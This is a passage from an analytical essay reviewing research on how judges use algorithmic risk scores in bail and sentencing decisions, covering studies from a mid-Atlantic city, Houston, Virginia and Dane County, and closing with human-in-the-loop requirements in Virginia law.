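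The city's instrument gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scores were based on facts such as age, criminal record, type of charge and whether the defendant was on probation. The instrument recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest. Judges could override its recommendations, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

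The judge also received private information in a written report, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address, and any notes by a pretrial officer about mental illness or a threat to a victim. Judges generally decided based on this report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The study therefore tests how judges use extra written facts and provides little evidence about whether meeting the defendant improves the decision.

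A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both forecast equally well. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 with the lowest scores. Because the number released is the same, any difference in misconduct has to come from disagreement about which people to release.

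They used differences between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including those whom some judges had jailed.

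Angelova and colleagues estimate in their working paper that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same shares. The working paper's standard error is about 6 points, so the true share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anything from almost none to about a fifth. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates.

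The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. This figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way. It arises because 15.9% of the people judges released committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released. If that estimate is right, the judges tended to jail people who were safer than those they released. Releasing everyone would then lower the misconduct rate among released people, but total misconduct would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 defendants in every 100.

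Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges might have been pursuing something other than low misconduct. They repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only new arrests for violence, and the results were similar. When they split defendants by race, age, education and charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. So it's unlikely that the judges did badly because they were deliberately sparing one of these groups, such as the young. The results don't rule out leniency for reasons found in every group, such as caring for a sick parent.

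### What the better judges noticed

When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. This suggests that the better judges weren't just lucky, although luck would make some judges look good in any year. Years of experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict who would do well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

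The researchers counted a judge as better if there was more than a 10% chance that she had beaten the algorithm, a low threshold that may have included some judges who had not. Even so, the better judges as a group had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

The better and weaker judges used recorded facts in almost the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. So the same kind of report seems to have helped one group and hurt the other, presumably because they interpreted its private information differently.

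Weaker judges were more reluctant than better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by the pretrial officer as a particular concern, even though both predicted misconduct.

The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about what mattered in deciding whether to require bail money. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and the defendant's finances, while weaker judges gave more weight to race. Their decisions differed in similar ways. With defendants who had the same score, weaker judges required money about 10 percentage points more often. Better judges were about 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions and about 13 points more likely to order supervision.

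This suggests another explanation for the better judges' results. A judge who notices an addiction may predict more accurately that the defendant will miss court, or she may send him to treatment and make him less likely to miss it. The study can't fully separate these two effects. A judge who asks what help an offender needs may improve the result without predicting better, and a score that only ranks people by risk wouldn't show her what help to give.

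The better judges were also working with an instrument that left out addiction, mental health and money. Many sentencing instruments already cover some of these. Once a questionnaire records a man's heroin addiction, it is no longer private information, and a judge who is good at noticing addiction loses part of her advantage. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the facts that skilled judges use. Adding a defendant's finances would bring back Starr's objection to scoring people for being poor.

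Weaker judges also reacted to things that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent felony while on release, their release rate fell by about 6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Better judges showed no clear change. The judge usually hadn't released the arrested person, and the arrest revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. Among all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white ones. The misconduct rate among the people they released hardly changed.

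Elections had a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct again changed little. A judge could therefore jail a defendant in late October whom the same judge would have released in the summer, even though nothing about the defendant had changed.

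### Simple rules in Houston

Judges tend to say they consider many factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton in which a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If judges usually decide by a short rule, information only they can see may affect fewer cases than they think.

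Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for such rules in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They used 22,361 bail cases from 2020 to early 2025, decided by 21 magistrates. In each case, a magistrate heard from a prosecutor and a public defender and then chose between a personal bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and a secured bond, which requires money. Magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of the cases.

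The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's choices with small decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions in which each answer determines the next, such as whether the defendant is under 25 and then whether he has missed court before. Many trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so for each magistrate the researchers collected all the trees that fit nearly as well as the best one. In about 18% of cases, none of these trees matched the magistrate's decision. The share ranged from 2% for one magistrate to 33% for another.

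They read the paperwork for 100 of these unexplained cases and found that every one involved a mistake on the form, charges or custody outside the county, or details the magistrate knew but the data lacked. In one, the defendant had missed court, which normally counts against release. He told the magistrate he had been in custody elsewhere at the time, and the magistrate granted a personal bond. In two other cases, the data showed the same class of family assault. One man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate granted a personal bond only to the first man.

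Manchanda and colleagues call all of this noise, meaning that their data were a poor record of what the magistrates knew. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would call much of it private information. The case of the man in custody elsewhere is about as close as a real court comes to Meehl's example of the professor, because the man's explanation was easy to check and changed the meaning of a recorded fact.

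After removing the unexplained cases, the researchers fitted a decision tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions, allowing up to five questions in a row. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of those decisions. That figure overstates how rule-bound the magistrates were, because the hardest cases had already been removed. For a magistrate with the average share of unexplained cases, 85% of the rest is about 70% of all his decisions, which is still a lot for a few questions about age, warrants and past charges to account for.

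The magistrates' rules differed. Age mattered for all the magistrates, but whether the defendant was Black ranked among the 15 most important facts for only 12 of them. The decision trees for two magistrates gave opposite results in 305 of 326 cases in which the defendant was 24 or under, was accused of assaulting a relative, and had at most one earlier warrant.

Manchanda and colleagues also matched cases with similar recorded facts. The same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. They compare the 55% to random guessing. That comparison is questionable, because two magistrates who each granted personal bonds at random in 17.5% of cases would agree about 71% of the time. The matched sample probably had a more even mix of outcomes, because it gave equal weight to magistrates with few cases and those with many.

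The gap between 76% and 55% is more revealing. Private information can explain why two cases that look the same on paper end differently, but it should do so about as often whether one magistrate decides both cases or two magistrates decide one each. The extra disagreement between magistrates must therefore come mostly from the magistrates, unless some of them regularly received different kinds of cases and the data didn't capture this. Some of it may reflect reasonable differences over how much risk to accept.

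The Houston study shows that unrecorded details affect magistrates' decisions. It doesn't show whether those decisions turn out better than ones that follow a rule, because it didn't measure whether released defendants came back to court or committed new crimes.

### Meeting the person

None of this shows what a judge gains from talking to an offender. In a discouraging 2013 study, the psychologists Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson asked students to predict other students' semester grades. They gave the forecasters each student's past grades and course schedule, and told them that past grades were the best predictor. The forecasters also interviewed one of the students whose grades they had to predict, but their predictions were more accurate for the students they hadn't met.

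Some of the interviewees had secret instructions to answer at random, using a code based on the first letters of the last two words of each question. None of the interviewers noticed. They felt they had got to know these students at least as well as interviewers who received honest answers did. When the researchers described the different kinds of interview to other students, most said they would rather have a random interview than none.

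In the experiment, people made a coherent story out of meaningless answers and gave it weight they should have given to past grades, which were a good predictor. A judge listening to an apology could easily do the same, and the survey by Bennett and Robbins found that apparent remorse impresses judges more than anything else. But the interviewers were students with nothing at stake, and a semester's grades are unusually easy to predict from earlier ones. A sentencing judge also has a lawyer on each side who can challenge a false story.

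By contrast, the economist Ilyana Kuziemko found in a study of parole in Georgia, also published in 2013, that the parole board had identified the riskier prisoners. In 1981 the state released about 900 prisoners early because its prisons were overcrowded. The board had already decided how long to hold each of them, so Kuziemko could compare its judgement with what happened after their release. Among prisoners with similar sentences who had served similar time, those whom the board had planned to keep longer were more likely to return to prison.

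She also studied a later reform that took away most of the board's discretion over people convicted of certain crimes. Those prisoners broke more prison rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and reoffended more often than prisoners the reform didn't affect. People seem to have behaved better when someone would later review their behaviour and could reward it. A score based on age and past convictions can't give prisoners the same incentive, because it improves only as they get older, however well they behave.

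Georgia's board had advantages that Dana's students lacked. It decided partway through a sentence, when there was a record of the prisoner's behaviour, and it had statistical guidelines to start from. Kuziemko's findings therefore support letting people use their judgement when they have good information. They fit with Jason Pepper's case, where the court learned much more from his five years of work and study than it could have from his first hearing. But they don't show that a face-to-face meeting improves a forecast, because the board's members usually voted on a written file without meeting the prisoner.

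### From bail to sentencing

Angelova and colleagues, like Kleinberg and colleagues before them, accept that a sentencing judge who departs from a forecast hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Counting her among the 90% could mean treating her view of what the offender deserves as a bad prediction.

Sentencing judges may also have more information than bail judges. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) describes bail judges as mostly untrained and deciding on the spot, with limited information and little or no contact with defendants. A sentencing judge may have a long pre-sentence report, letters from an employer and an hour with the offender. That could give her far more useful private information than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had. It also gives her more to misread, and in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, longer descriptions hardly helped people.

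Sentencing forecasts also cover a longer period than bail forecasts. A girlfriend who makes sure that a man gets to court next month may leave him before a three-year follow-up ends. The sentence can also affect the outcome by making him lose his job or getting him into treatment. In bail cases, researchers can ask what would have happened if a judge had released a different 80 people out of 100. But a sentencing judge chooses among many punishments, so researchers can't compare her with an algorithm at a single release rate.

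The bail results are therefore a reason to doubt a sentencing judge who is confident she can spot the exceptions, but they don't show what share of sentencing judges would beat a risk score. That share could be higher than 10%, because sentencing judges know more, or lower, because they seldom learn how their forecasts turned out.

In a better study, sentencing judges would give forecasts as well as sentences. A judge would first see only the recorded facts and estimate the chance that the offender would be convicted of a new crime within three years if he stayed in the community. She would revise her estimate after reading the pre-sentence report, and again after the hearing. Researchers could then compare each estimate with the risk score and with what the offender did. If her forecasts improved after the report but got worse after the hearing, the report would be helping her and the hearing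 would be misleading her.

Another judge could read a transcript of the same hearing without seeing the offender. If the judge in the courtroom forecast better, she would have learned something from the offender's presence that she could not have learned from his words alone. Courts sometimes agree to experiments like this, and a Wisconsin court has already let researchers decide at random whether a bail judge saw a risk score.

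The study would need thousands of cases and several years of follow-up. It would also face the usual problem that nobody can observe what imprisoned offenders would have done outside, though assigning cases to judges at random would help. Asking a judge for a numerical forecast might also make her think more about risk and pass a different sentence. To avoid that, the researchers could collect forecasts from judges who watch the hearing but have no part in deciding the sentence.

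## Whether judges attend less to the person once they have a score

A judge may be able to learn things about an offender that no questionnaire records, but a score could lead her to stop using what she learns, or keep her from learning it. Pruss complains that many studies assume, without evidence, that officials rely on predictive instruments uncritically. Researchers have now studied what judges do with scores in several American courts, though more often at bail than at sentencing.

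A score could make a judge rely less on knowledge of the person in three ways. She might defer to it on a question that she would otherwise have settled by reading the file and listening. She might use it as cover, choosing the decision that she could most easily defend if the offender committed another crime. Or the probation officer might write the pre-sentence report around the facts that the instrument counts, so that the judge learns less about the offender's life.

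Nobody can measure a judge's attention directly, so researchers measure sentences. But a score can change a sentence without making the judge look less closely at the offender. Suppose a judge has read everything about a shoplifter and can't choose between probation and four months in jail. She chooses probation because his risk score is low. The score changed the result, but she knew and considered as much about him as before. Stronger evidence of displacement would be a change in how much the other things she knew about him counted, or in how they counted, once she had the score.

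### The box on Virginia's cover sheet

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) is the most thorough study of sentencing. It examines the instrument that Virginia adopted statewide in 2002 for drug, larceny and fraud offenders whom the guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in a worksheet, and if the total score is below the cut-off, the cover sheet shows a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the recommended sentence. Judges have to turn past the cover sheet to find the score itself, and they are free to ignore the recommendation.

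Offenders who score just below the cut-off are almost the same, on average, as those who score just above it, so a clear difference in their sentences must come from the tick. In a 2024 journal article, Stevenson and Doleac found that those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), the supplement to that version, gives almost the same percentage and puts the gap at about 1¾ months, when the average sentence was just under 11 months. The margin of error is wide, from almost nothing to more than three months.

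The recommendation influenced sentences, but judges often rejected it. They followed 44% of the recommendations for an alternative to jail or prison, and gave an alternative to 16% of the offenders who were not recommended for one. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a later law article, cites different figures from the same research, 43% and 27%.

Judges may not have caused the whole effect. Around nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and the lawyers could see the worksheet while they negotiated. If a prosecutor offered probation because of the tick, and the judge approved the deal, the score had already influenced the sentence before the judge considered the offender.

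### An empty box

Virginia intended the instrument only to make sentences more lenient. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders' sentences in the two years before and after its adoption, using offenders it didn't cover to account for other changes in sentencing. They found no clear overall change in how many eligible offenders went to jail or prison, or for how long. But sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

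Judges or prosecutors seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for an alternative to jail as a warning. A man who would have received probation in 2001 might go to jail in 2003 because he didn't have that recommendation. This is a serious problem for the idea, popular with supporters of Virginia's scheme, that a score can reduce some sentences without increasing others.

Reoffending did not fall, though it should have if prison places had gone to riskier people. The 2019 version reports a rise of about one percentage point in the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years. The supplement to the published version estimates the rise at 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Most other measures of reoffending show no clear change either, and Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the instrument produced no detectable gain in public safety.

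One reason may be that the instrument predicted poorly. Its AUC was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers built their own model using many more facts and reached only 0.59. They think the AUC is low because the eligible offenders were so alike, all convicted of fairly minor non-violent crimes. An instrument gets a higher AUC when the group includes people as different as teenage drug sellers and 70-year-olds leaving prison after a murder sentence.

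### What still counted besides the score

The other reason is that judges continued to be lenient with young offenders. After Virginia adopted the instrument, offenders under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been about 15 points according to the 2019 version, and between 8 and 16 in the supplement's variants. The actual increase was therefore perhaps a quarter to a half of what full compliance would have produced, probably because judges thought young offenders less to blame.

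The supplement also shows which other factors were associated with shorter or longer sentences among people with the same risk score. The percentages below, converted from its estimates, compare offenders who also had the same recommended sentence, and adjust for differences between judges and for the researchers' own estimate of risk.

| Offender | Difference in sentence |
|---|---|
| Under 23, compared with older | 23% shorter |
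| Woman, compared with a man | 12% shorter |
| Married, compared with unmarried | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed, compared with employed | 7% shorter |
| Black, compared with other offenders | 13% longer |

A judge who simply deferred to the score would produce no such differences. Some of them may still come from how the instrument works, because youth adds points. A young man with the same score as an older one will usually have a lighter record, which could earn him a shorter sentence. But controlling for the recommended sentence, which also reflects the record, hardly reduces the gap.

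As the last row of the table shows, a judge who sets the score aside may not understand the person any better. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the instrument had changed racial disparities statewide. But in the half of courts where it seemed to have the most influence, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17% relative to those for white offenders. This was partly because Black offenders had higher scores, and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white offenders than with high-scoring Black offenders.

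Sentences followed risk more closely once judges had the scores. Stevenson and Doleac predicted each offender's score from the recorded facts, including for people sentenced before the instrument existed. Even before adoption, people with higher predicted scores tended to receive harsher sentences. After adoption, this relationship became about 24% or 29% stronger, depending on how they measured sentence length. This is the closest the study comes to measuring displacement. It suggests that judges gave more weight to the facts behind the score, but had already been giving them a good deal of weight.

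The effect also faded, and the gap at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Stevenson had earlier found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where bail judges' use of a risk instrument rose sharply and then fell just as sharply. If scores were making judges consider the person less, the scores' influence should have grown as judges got used to them.

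### Psychics and useless forms

Judges' own accounts help explain why so many of them ignore recommendations. *Judging Risk*, by the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, reports a survey of Virginia's judges and an analysis of sentences from 2016. That year, 42% of the offenders labelled low-risk received an alternative sentence, close to what Stevenson and Doleac found for the early years. A strong majority of judges agreed that they should consider the risk of reoffending when sentencing these offenders, but only half said they always or almost always considered the instrument's results. One judge paid the worksheets very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." In the same survey, 38% of judges said they relied mainly on their experience on the bench.

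A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. *Risk and Resources*, based on 24 interviews in Virginia, found that use of the instrument depended on which programmes were available. A judge might accept that a heroin user is low-risk, want to send her to treatment, and jail her because the nearest clinic is full. Her case would count as the judge overriding the score, although nothing about her as a person had outweighed it.

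In Pennsylvania, judges receive only a note suggesting they get more information. Pruss recruited 15 of the 86 judges she approached. Two said they regularly looked at the note, but neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a pre-sentence report. Several asked Pruss where on the form the note appeared, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county used such an instrument. The state sentencing commission's figures show no change in how often judges order reports.

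About half of the judges worried that the instrument ignored the defendant's humanity. One feared "having a formula that takes away my ability to see the humanity" of people. But this was seldom their main reason for ignoring the instrument. Most found its note useless. They had settled habits about when to order a report, and nearly half didn't find the reports helpful, because in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

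Pennsylvania is a poor test of whether scores displace understanding because its judges never see a score. The note was supposed to make them learn more about the offender, but it didn't. A judge who ignored the note may have known the defendant well from a long conversation in court, or may have sentenced him after ten minutes with neither a score nor a report.

### A trial in Wisconsin

The cleanest evidence about the effect of a score comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed an experiment that randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment for a case. The two groups of defendants were otherwise alike, so any systematic difference in the decisions would have to come from the assessment. Overall, the assessment made little difference to the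 judge's decisions.

The team later asked whether the assessment at least helped the judge impose cash bail on the right people. Because cases were randomly assigned, both groups should contain about the same share of defendants who would misbehave if released. If fewer of the released defendants misbehave in one group, the judge must have imposed cash bail on more of the risky defendants there. The researchers found no improvement in accuracy. Replacing the judge with the assessment alone or with a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate.

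These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges defer to a score whenever they see one. They also differ from the New York and mid-Atlantic studies, in which algorithms did better than most judges. Those studies involved different algorithms and courts, and judges may find it easier to outperform a simple public scale. A weakness of the trial is that judges saw the assessment in some cases and not in others. After a few months, a judge might have been able to guess the assessment for a 20-year-old man who had missed two court dates, and might have been influenced by it even when it was missing.

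Judges in other bail courts also often override recommendations. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), New York City's instrument recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges agreed about half the time in non-violent cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70%. Averages can therefore hide a minority of judges who usually agree with the instrument. Some of these judges may be deferring to it, and others may just have similar views.

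*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes American immigration officers who almost never overrode a risk instrument's recommendation to detain someone, and suggests that their lack of independence may explain this. The article's author knew of no court where judges deferred so completely.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research on both bail and sentencing and conclude that scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on judges' decisions. That seems right for crude deference, where the judge reads a number and stops thinking.

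### Poor and affluent defendants

A small average effect can hide a large change in how judges understand particular people. In an experiment published in 2020, the psychologists Jennifer Skeem and Nicholas Scurich, with Monahan, asked 340 judges to sentence an imaginary defendant in a drug case. Some judges read about a relatively poor man and others about a relatively affluent one. Some also received a risk assessment. The table shows how likely the judges were to choose jail or prison.

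| Defendant | Without the risk assessment | With the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 46% | 61% |
| Relatively affluent | 60% | 44% |

The assessment reversed which of the two men judges were more likely to send to jail or prison. Across both defendants, the share of judges choosing jail or prison hardly changed, so a study that reported only the average would have found no effect.

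Without an assessment, judges may have treated poverty as mitigation, since someone with few chances in life is easier to excuse. Once they were thinking about risk, the same poverty may have looked like a reason to expect more crime. If so, the score changed how judges interpreted the defendant's poverty but didn't make them overlook it. That change is close to what critics of risk scores fear.

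The experiment used a single hypothetical case, described in writing. In Virginia's real cases, unemployed offenders received slightly shorter sentences than employed ones with the same score, which doesn't fit well with the idea that scores turn judges against the poor. The comparison isn't exact, because Virginia's instrument already counted unemployment and the study had no comparable figures from before the state adopted it. Still, a judge who has met an unemployed father and his children may find it harder to think of him only as a risk than a judge who reads a paragraph about an imaginary offender.

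### Something to point to

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 bail judges in four large American cities and counties and watched hearings in one of them. Most judges doubted the scores to some degree but used them when it suited them. One admitted using a low score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. Judges opened hearings by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they disagreed with a score, they began with the words "despite the" and added a brief remark about the case.

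A judge may reach a decision based on what she knows about the defendant and cite a score only afterwards. For example, she may release him because he has a job and a sister who will drive him to court, but mention only the score because it sounds safer. This denies the defendant an honest explanation and may mislead an appeal court, but it doesn't mean the judge ignored him.

Protection from blame matters more when it changes the judge's decision. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases in Kentucky in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation, and found that recommendations affect judges' incentives as well as informing them about risk. A judge who is criticised for releasing a defendant can say that the official instrument recommended it. Although judges had this protection whenever the recommendation was lenient, lenient recommendations benefited white defendants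 more than Black defendants with identical scores, widening the gap between them, because judges differed in how readily they followed the recommendations.

Virginia adopted a separate risk instrument for sex offenders in 2001. A high score can only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300%, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% afterwards. The forms gave judges no figures on how likely anyone was to reoffend, so judges can't have learned from them that rapists were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient, and several judges told them the same. They call this explanation the "Willie Horton" hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes while on leave featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential election.

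Cover can't explain everything that happened. Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply after the same change. The state had also begun using the risk score to calculate the recommended sentence for sexual assault but not for rape, which probably accounts for some of the difference between the two offences.

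If the hypothesis is right, the cover a low score provides can help a judge act on what she knows about someone. She may have thought for years that a particular kind of offender didn't need such a long sentence, but been afraid to say so. A high score has the opposite effect. Esthappan found that judges could suffer politically for releasing a high-scoring defendant who was then arrested again, but not for being harsher than a score suggested. Consistent with this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. A judge in that position may believe a defendant's account of how he has changed but be afraid to act on it.

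Judges in a hurry can use a score as a substitute for the file. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Brown, normally looks for the reasons behind a high score. When he has just rushed into court, he opens the file at the score because "I don't have time to go through all the file". This is a direct admission of displacement. The example comes from bail, but sentencing judges can be rushed too, and a judge who has read nothing would at least learn something from the score.

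Other judges in the study rejected scores because of the charge, not because of anything they knew about the defendant. Esthappan watched one judge detain a man with a low score while his lawyer was still speaking, as soon as she heard that his gun had an extended magazine.

### Before the report reaches the judge

All of these studies start with a judge considering a case. The criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat has studied an earlier stage, the writing of the pre-sentence report. In a 2010 article about Canada, she and Paula Maurutto argued that ordinary reports were now organised around the categories of risk instruments. They contrasted these reports with Gladue reports, which put an Indigenous offender's troubles in the context of their family and community history.

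Suppose a woman has stolen razor blades and baby milk from a pharmacy. Her partner, who has two convictions for theft, takes her wages and threatens her when she comes home with nothing to sell. A report written as a story would explain this in a paragraph, and a judge would probably blame her less. A report organised like the Level of Service questionnaire might mention a criminal partner under "companions", an unhappy relationship under "family" and money trouble under another heading. Every entry could be accurate, and each would make her look more likely to reoffend. The judge would have to work out that the partner was the reason for the theft.

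Headings also help a busy officer remember to ask about drinking or housing, and they make it easier for a judge to compare reports. Rosecrance's interviews with probation officers in the 1980s suggest that the older reports didn't necessarily describe the offender in detail. If an officer would have left out the offender's life story anyway, the risk instrument didn't displace it.

Officers also tinker with an instrument's criteria until the result matches their own assessment of the person. Esthappan cites research on this by Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Sarah Turnbull, among others. An officer who believes that the woman will be safe once she leaves her partner might score her attitude generously to keep her out of the high band. The officer's knowledge of her then affects the score, but the judge can't see how.

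Of the three routes, this one seems to have been tested least. Interviews with officers and close readings of reports don't show whether judges pass different sentences as a result. The best studies of scores can't show it either. In Dane County, the judge got the same other information about a defendant with or without the assessment. In Virginia, nothing suggests that officers wrote differently about offenders on either side of the cut-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework has the same gap. It assumes that the judge already has the information the instrument can't capture when she gets the score, but she may have less of it if the report has changed.

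The finding of "modest effects" therefore applies to adding a score to a file, and is weak evidence about the effects of rewriting the file. Researchers could learn more by comparing Pennsylvania counties that include a long risk and needs assessment in their pre-sentence reports with those that don't. They could also give judges two versions of a report containing the same facts, one written as a story and one under risk headings, and compare the sentences. If most judges who read the story gave the woman from the pharmacy probation, and most who read the headings gave her jail, the layout of the report would have affected her sentence more than Virginia's tick affected offenders near the cut-off.

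Language models make the question more pressing because they can turn an interview into a finished report in seconds. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice in England and Wales set out plans to give more probation officers a tool that transcribes and summarises their meetings with offenders. An officer who spends less time typing may have more time to listen. But a summary omits some of what was said, and the software initially selects what to keep.

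The closest evidence on what gets lost when language models summarise case notes comes from social care. In a study published in 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took notes about 617 older people, swapped only the gender in each, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma model tended to describe men's health problems more seriously than women's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Newer models may do better, but a probation service would have to run a similar test on its own tool to find out. A judge who saw only the summary could not tell whether anything was missing, but the offender's lawyer could check it against a recording of the interview if the service kept one.

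## Whether keeping a human decision-maker protects the offender

Courts that use risk scores still leave the sentence to a judge, and some legislatures now require this. Engineers call this arrangement a *human in the loop*, meaning that a machine's output may inform a decision but a person must make or approve it. Legislators usually present the requirement as a protection for the offender. How much it protects him depends on what the judge is supposed to do and whether she can do it.

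### What the human is for

Suppose a state let a computer sentence burglars, and it gave one man three years. A human judge might notice that the computer had counted his cousin's convictions as his own. She could hear him argue that three years is too long, tell him why she agreed or disagreed, and take responsibility for the result. She could also shorten the sentence because his daughter is dying.

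Catching errors is the only one of these jobs that requires the judge to be more accurate than the computer, and only in the cases where she overrides it. The bail studies suggest that this is hard, since most judges' overrides made the results worse. Mistakes in the record are easier to fix than mistakes in the forecast, because finding them doesn't require predicting who will reoffend. For example, a clerk can tell from the dates of birth that two men's records have been mixed up.

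A judge also hears the offender, gives reasons, takes responsibility and can show mercy. A hearing can be valuable even if her forecasts are no more accurate than a risk score, but she has to be willing to change her mind. The reasons she gives have to be her real ones, and Esthappan's interviews suggest that judges sometimes cite a score as cover for decisions they made on other grounds. She can fairly take responsibility only if she could have decided otherwise. Mercy can't be accurate or inaccurate, because nothing that happens later will show whether an offender's dying daughter justified taking six months off the sentence.

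In a 2020 article, the law professor Aziz Huq argued against a general right to a human decision. He considered accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that a machine's decisions are poorly reasoned or insufficiently individual, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none of these justifies such a right everywhere. He would usually favour a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and he thinks this right could also address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

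Huq judges the limits of machine decisions by what predictive tools can technically do. Those limits matter a great deal at sentencing, because a predictive tool learns from recorded outcomes and no record shows what a burglar deserved. His argument is therefore strong for the forecast of risk but much weaker for the rest of the sentencing decision.

Law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman worry about how machines might change people's idea of justice. Their 2019 article contrasts "equitable justice", which relies on moral judgement in each case, with "codified justice", which emphasises standard treatment. They expect AI in court to push judges and the public towards codified justice, because it is cheap and at least looks impartial. Judges could then still have the power to show mercy but come to see using it as a mistake.

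They also consider dividing the work between people and machines, but think this would bring its own problems. One possible problem is sorting the cases. If machines handled routine burglaries and judges took the unusual ones, something would first have to identify which were unusual. A man whose daughter was dying might never reach a judge because nobody had recorded her illness.

### What Virginia and the European Union require

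The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires a judicial officer or other responsible person to make all decisions about bail, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, and forbids making them "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants can challenge a tool's recommendation in any way the law permits. Pope, in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, quotes the bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, who wanted to prevent over-reliance on AI and keep human judgement central.

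The statute sets no minimum for the human's involvement, so a judge who glanced at a printout and signed it would arguably comply. The judge doesn't have to understand the tool or explain how she used it. The provision on challenges seems to add no new right, so a defendant who couldn't question a secret formula before still can't. Over-reliance also wasn't an obvious problem in Virginia's sentencing courts, where judges rejected more than half of the risk instrument's recommendations for alternatives to prison. The rule will matter more if someone proposes letting a machine decide sentences.

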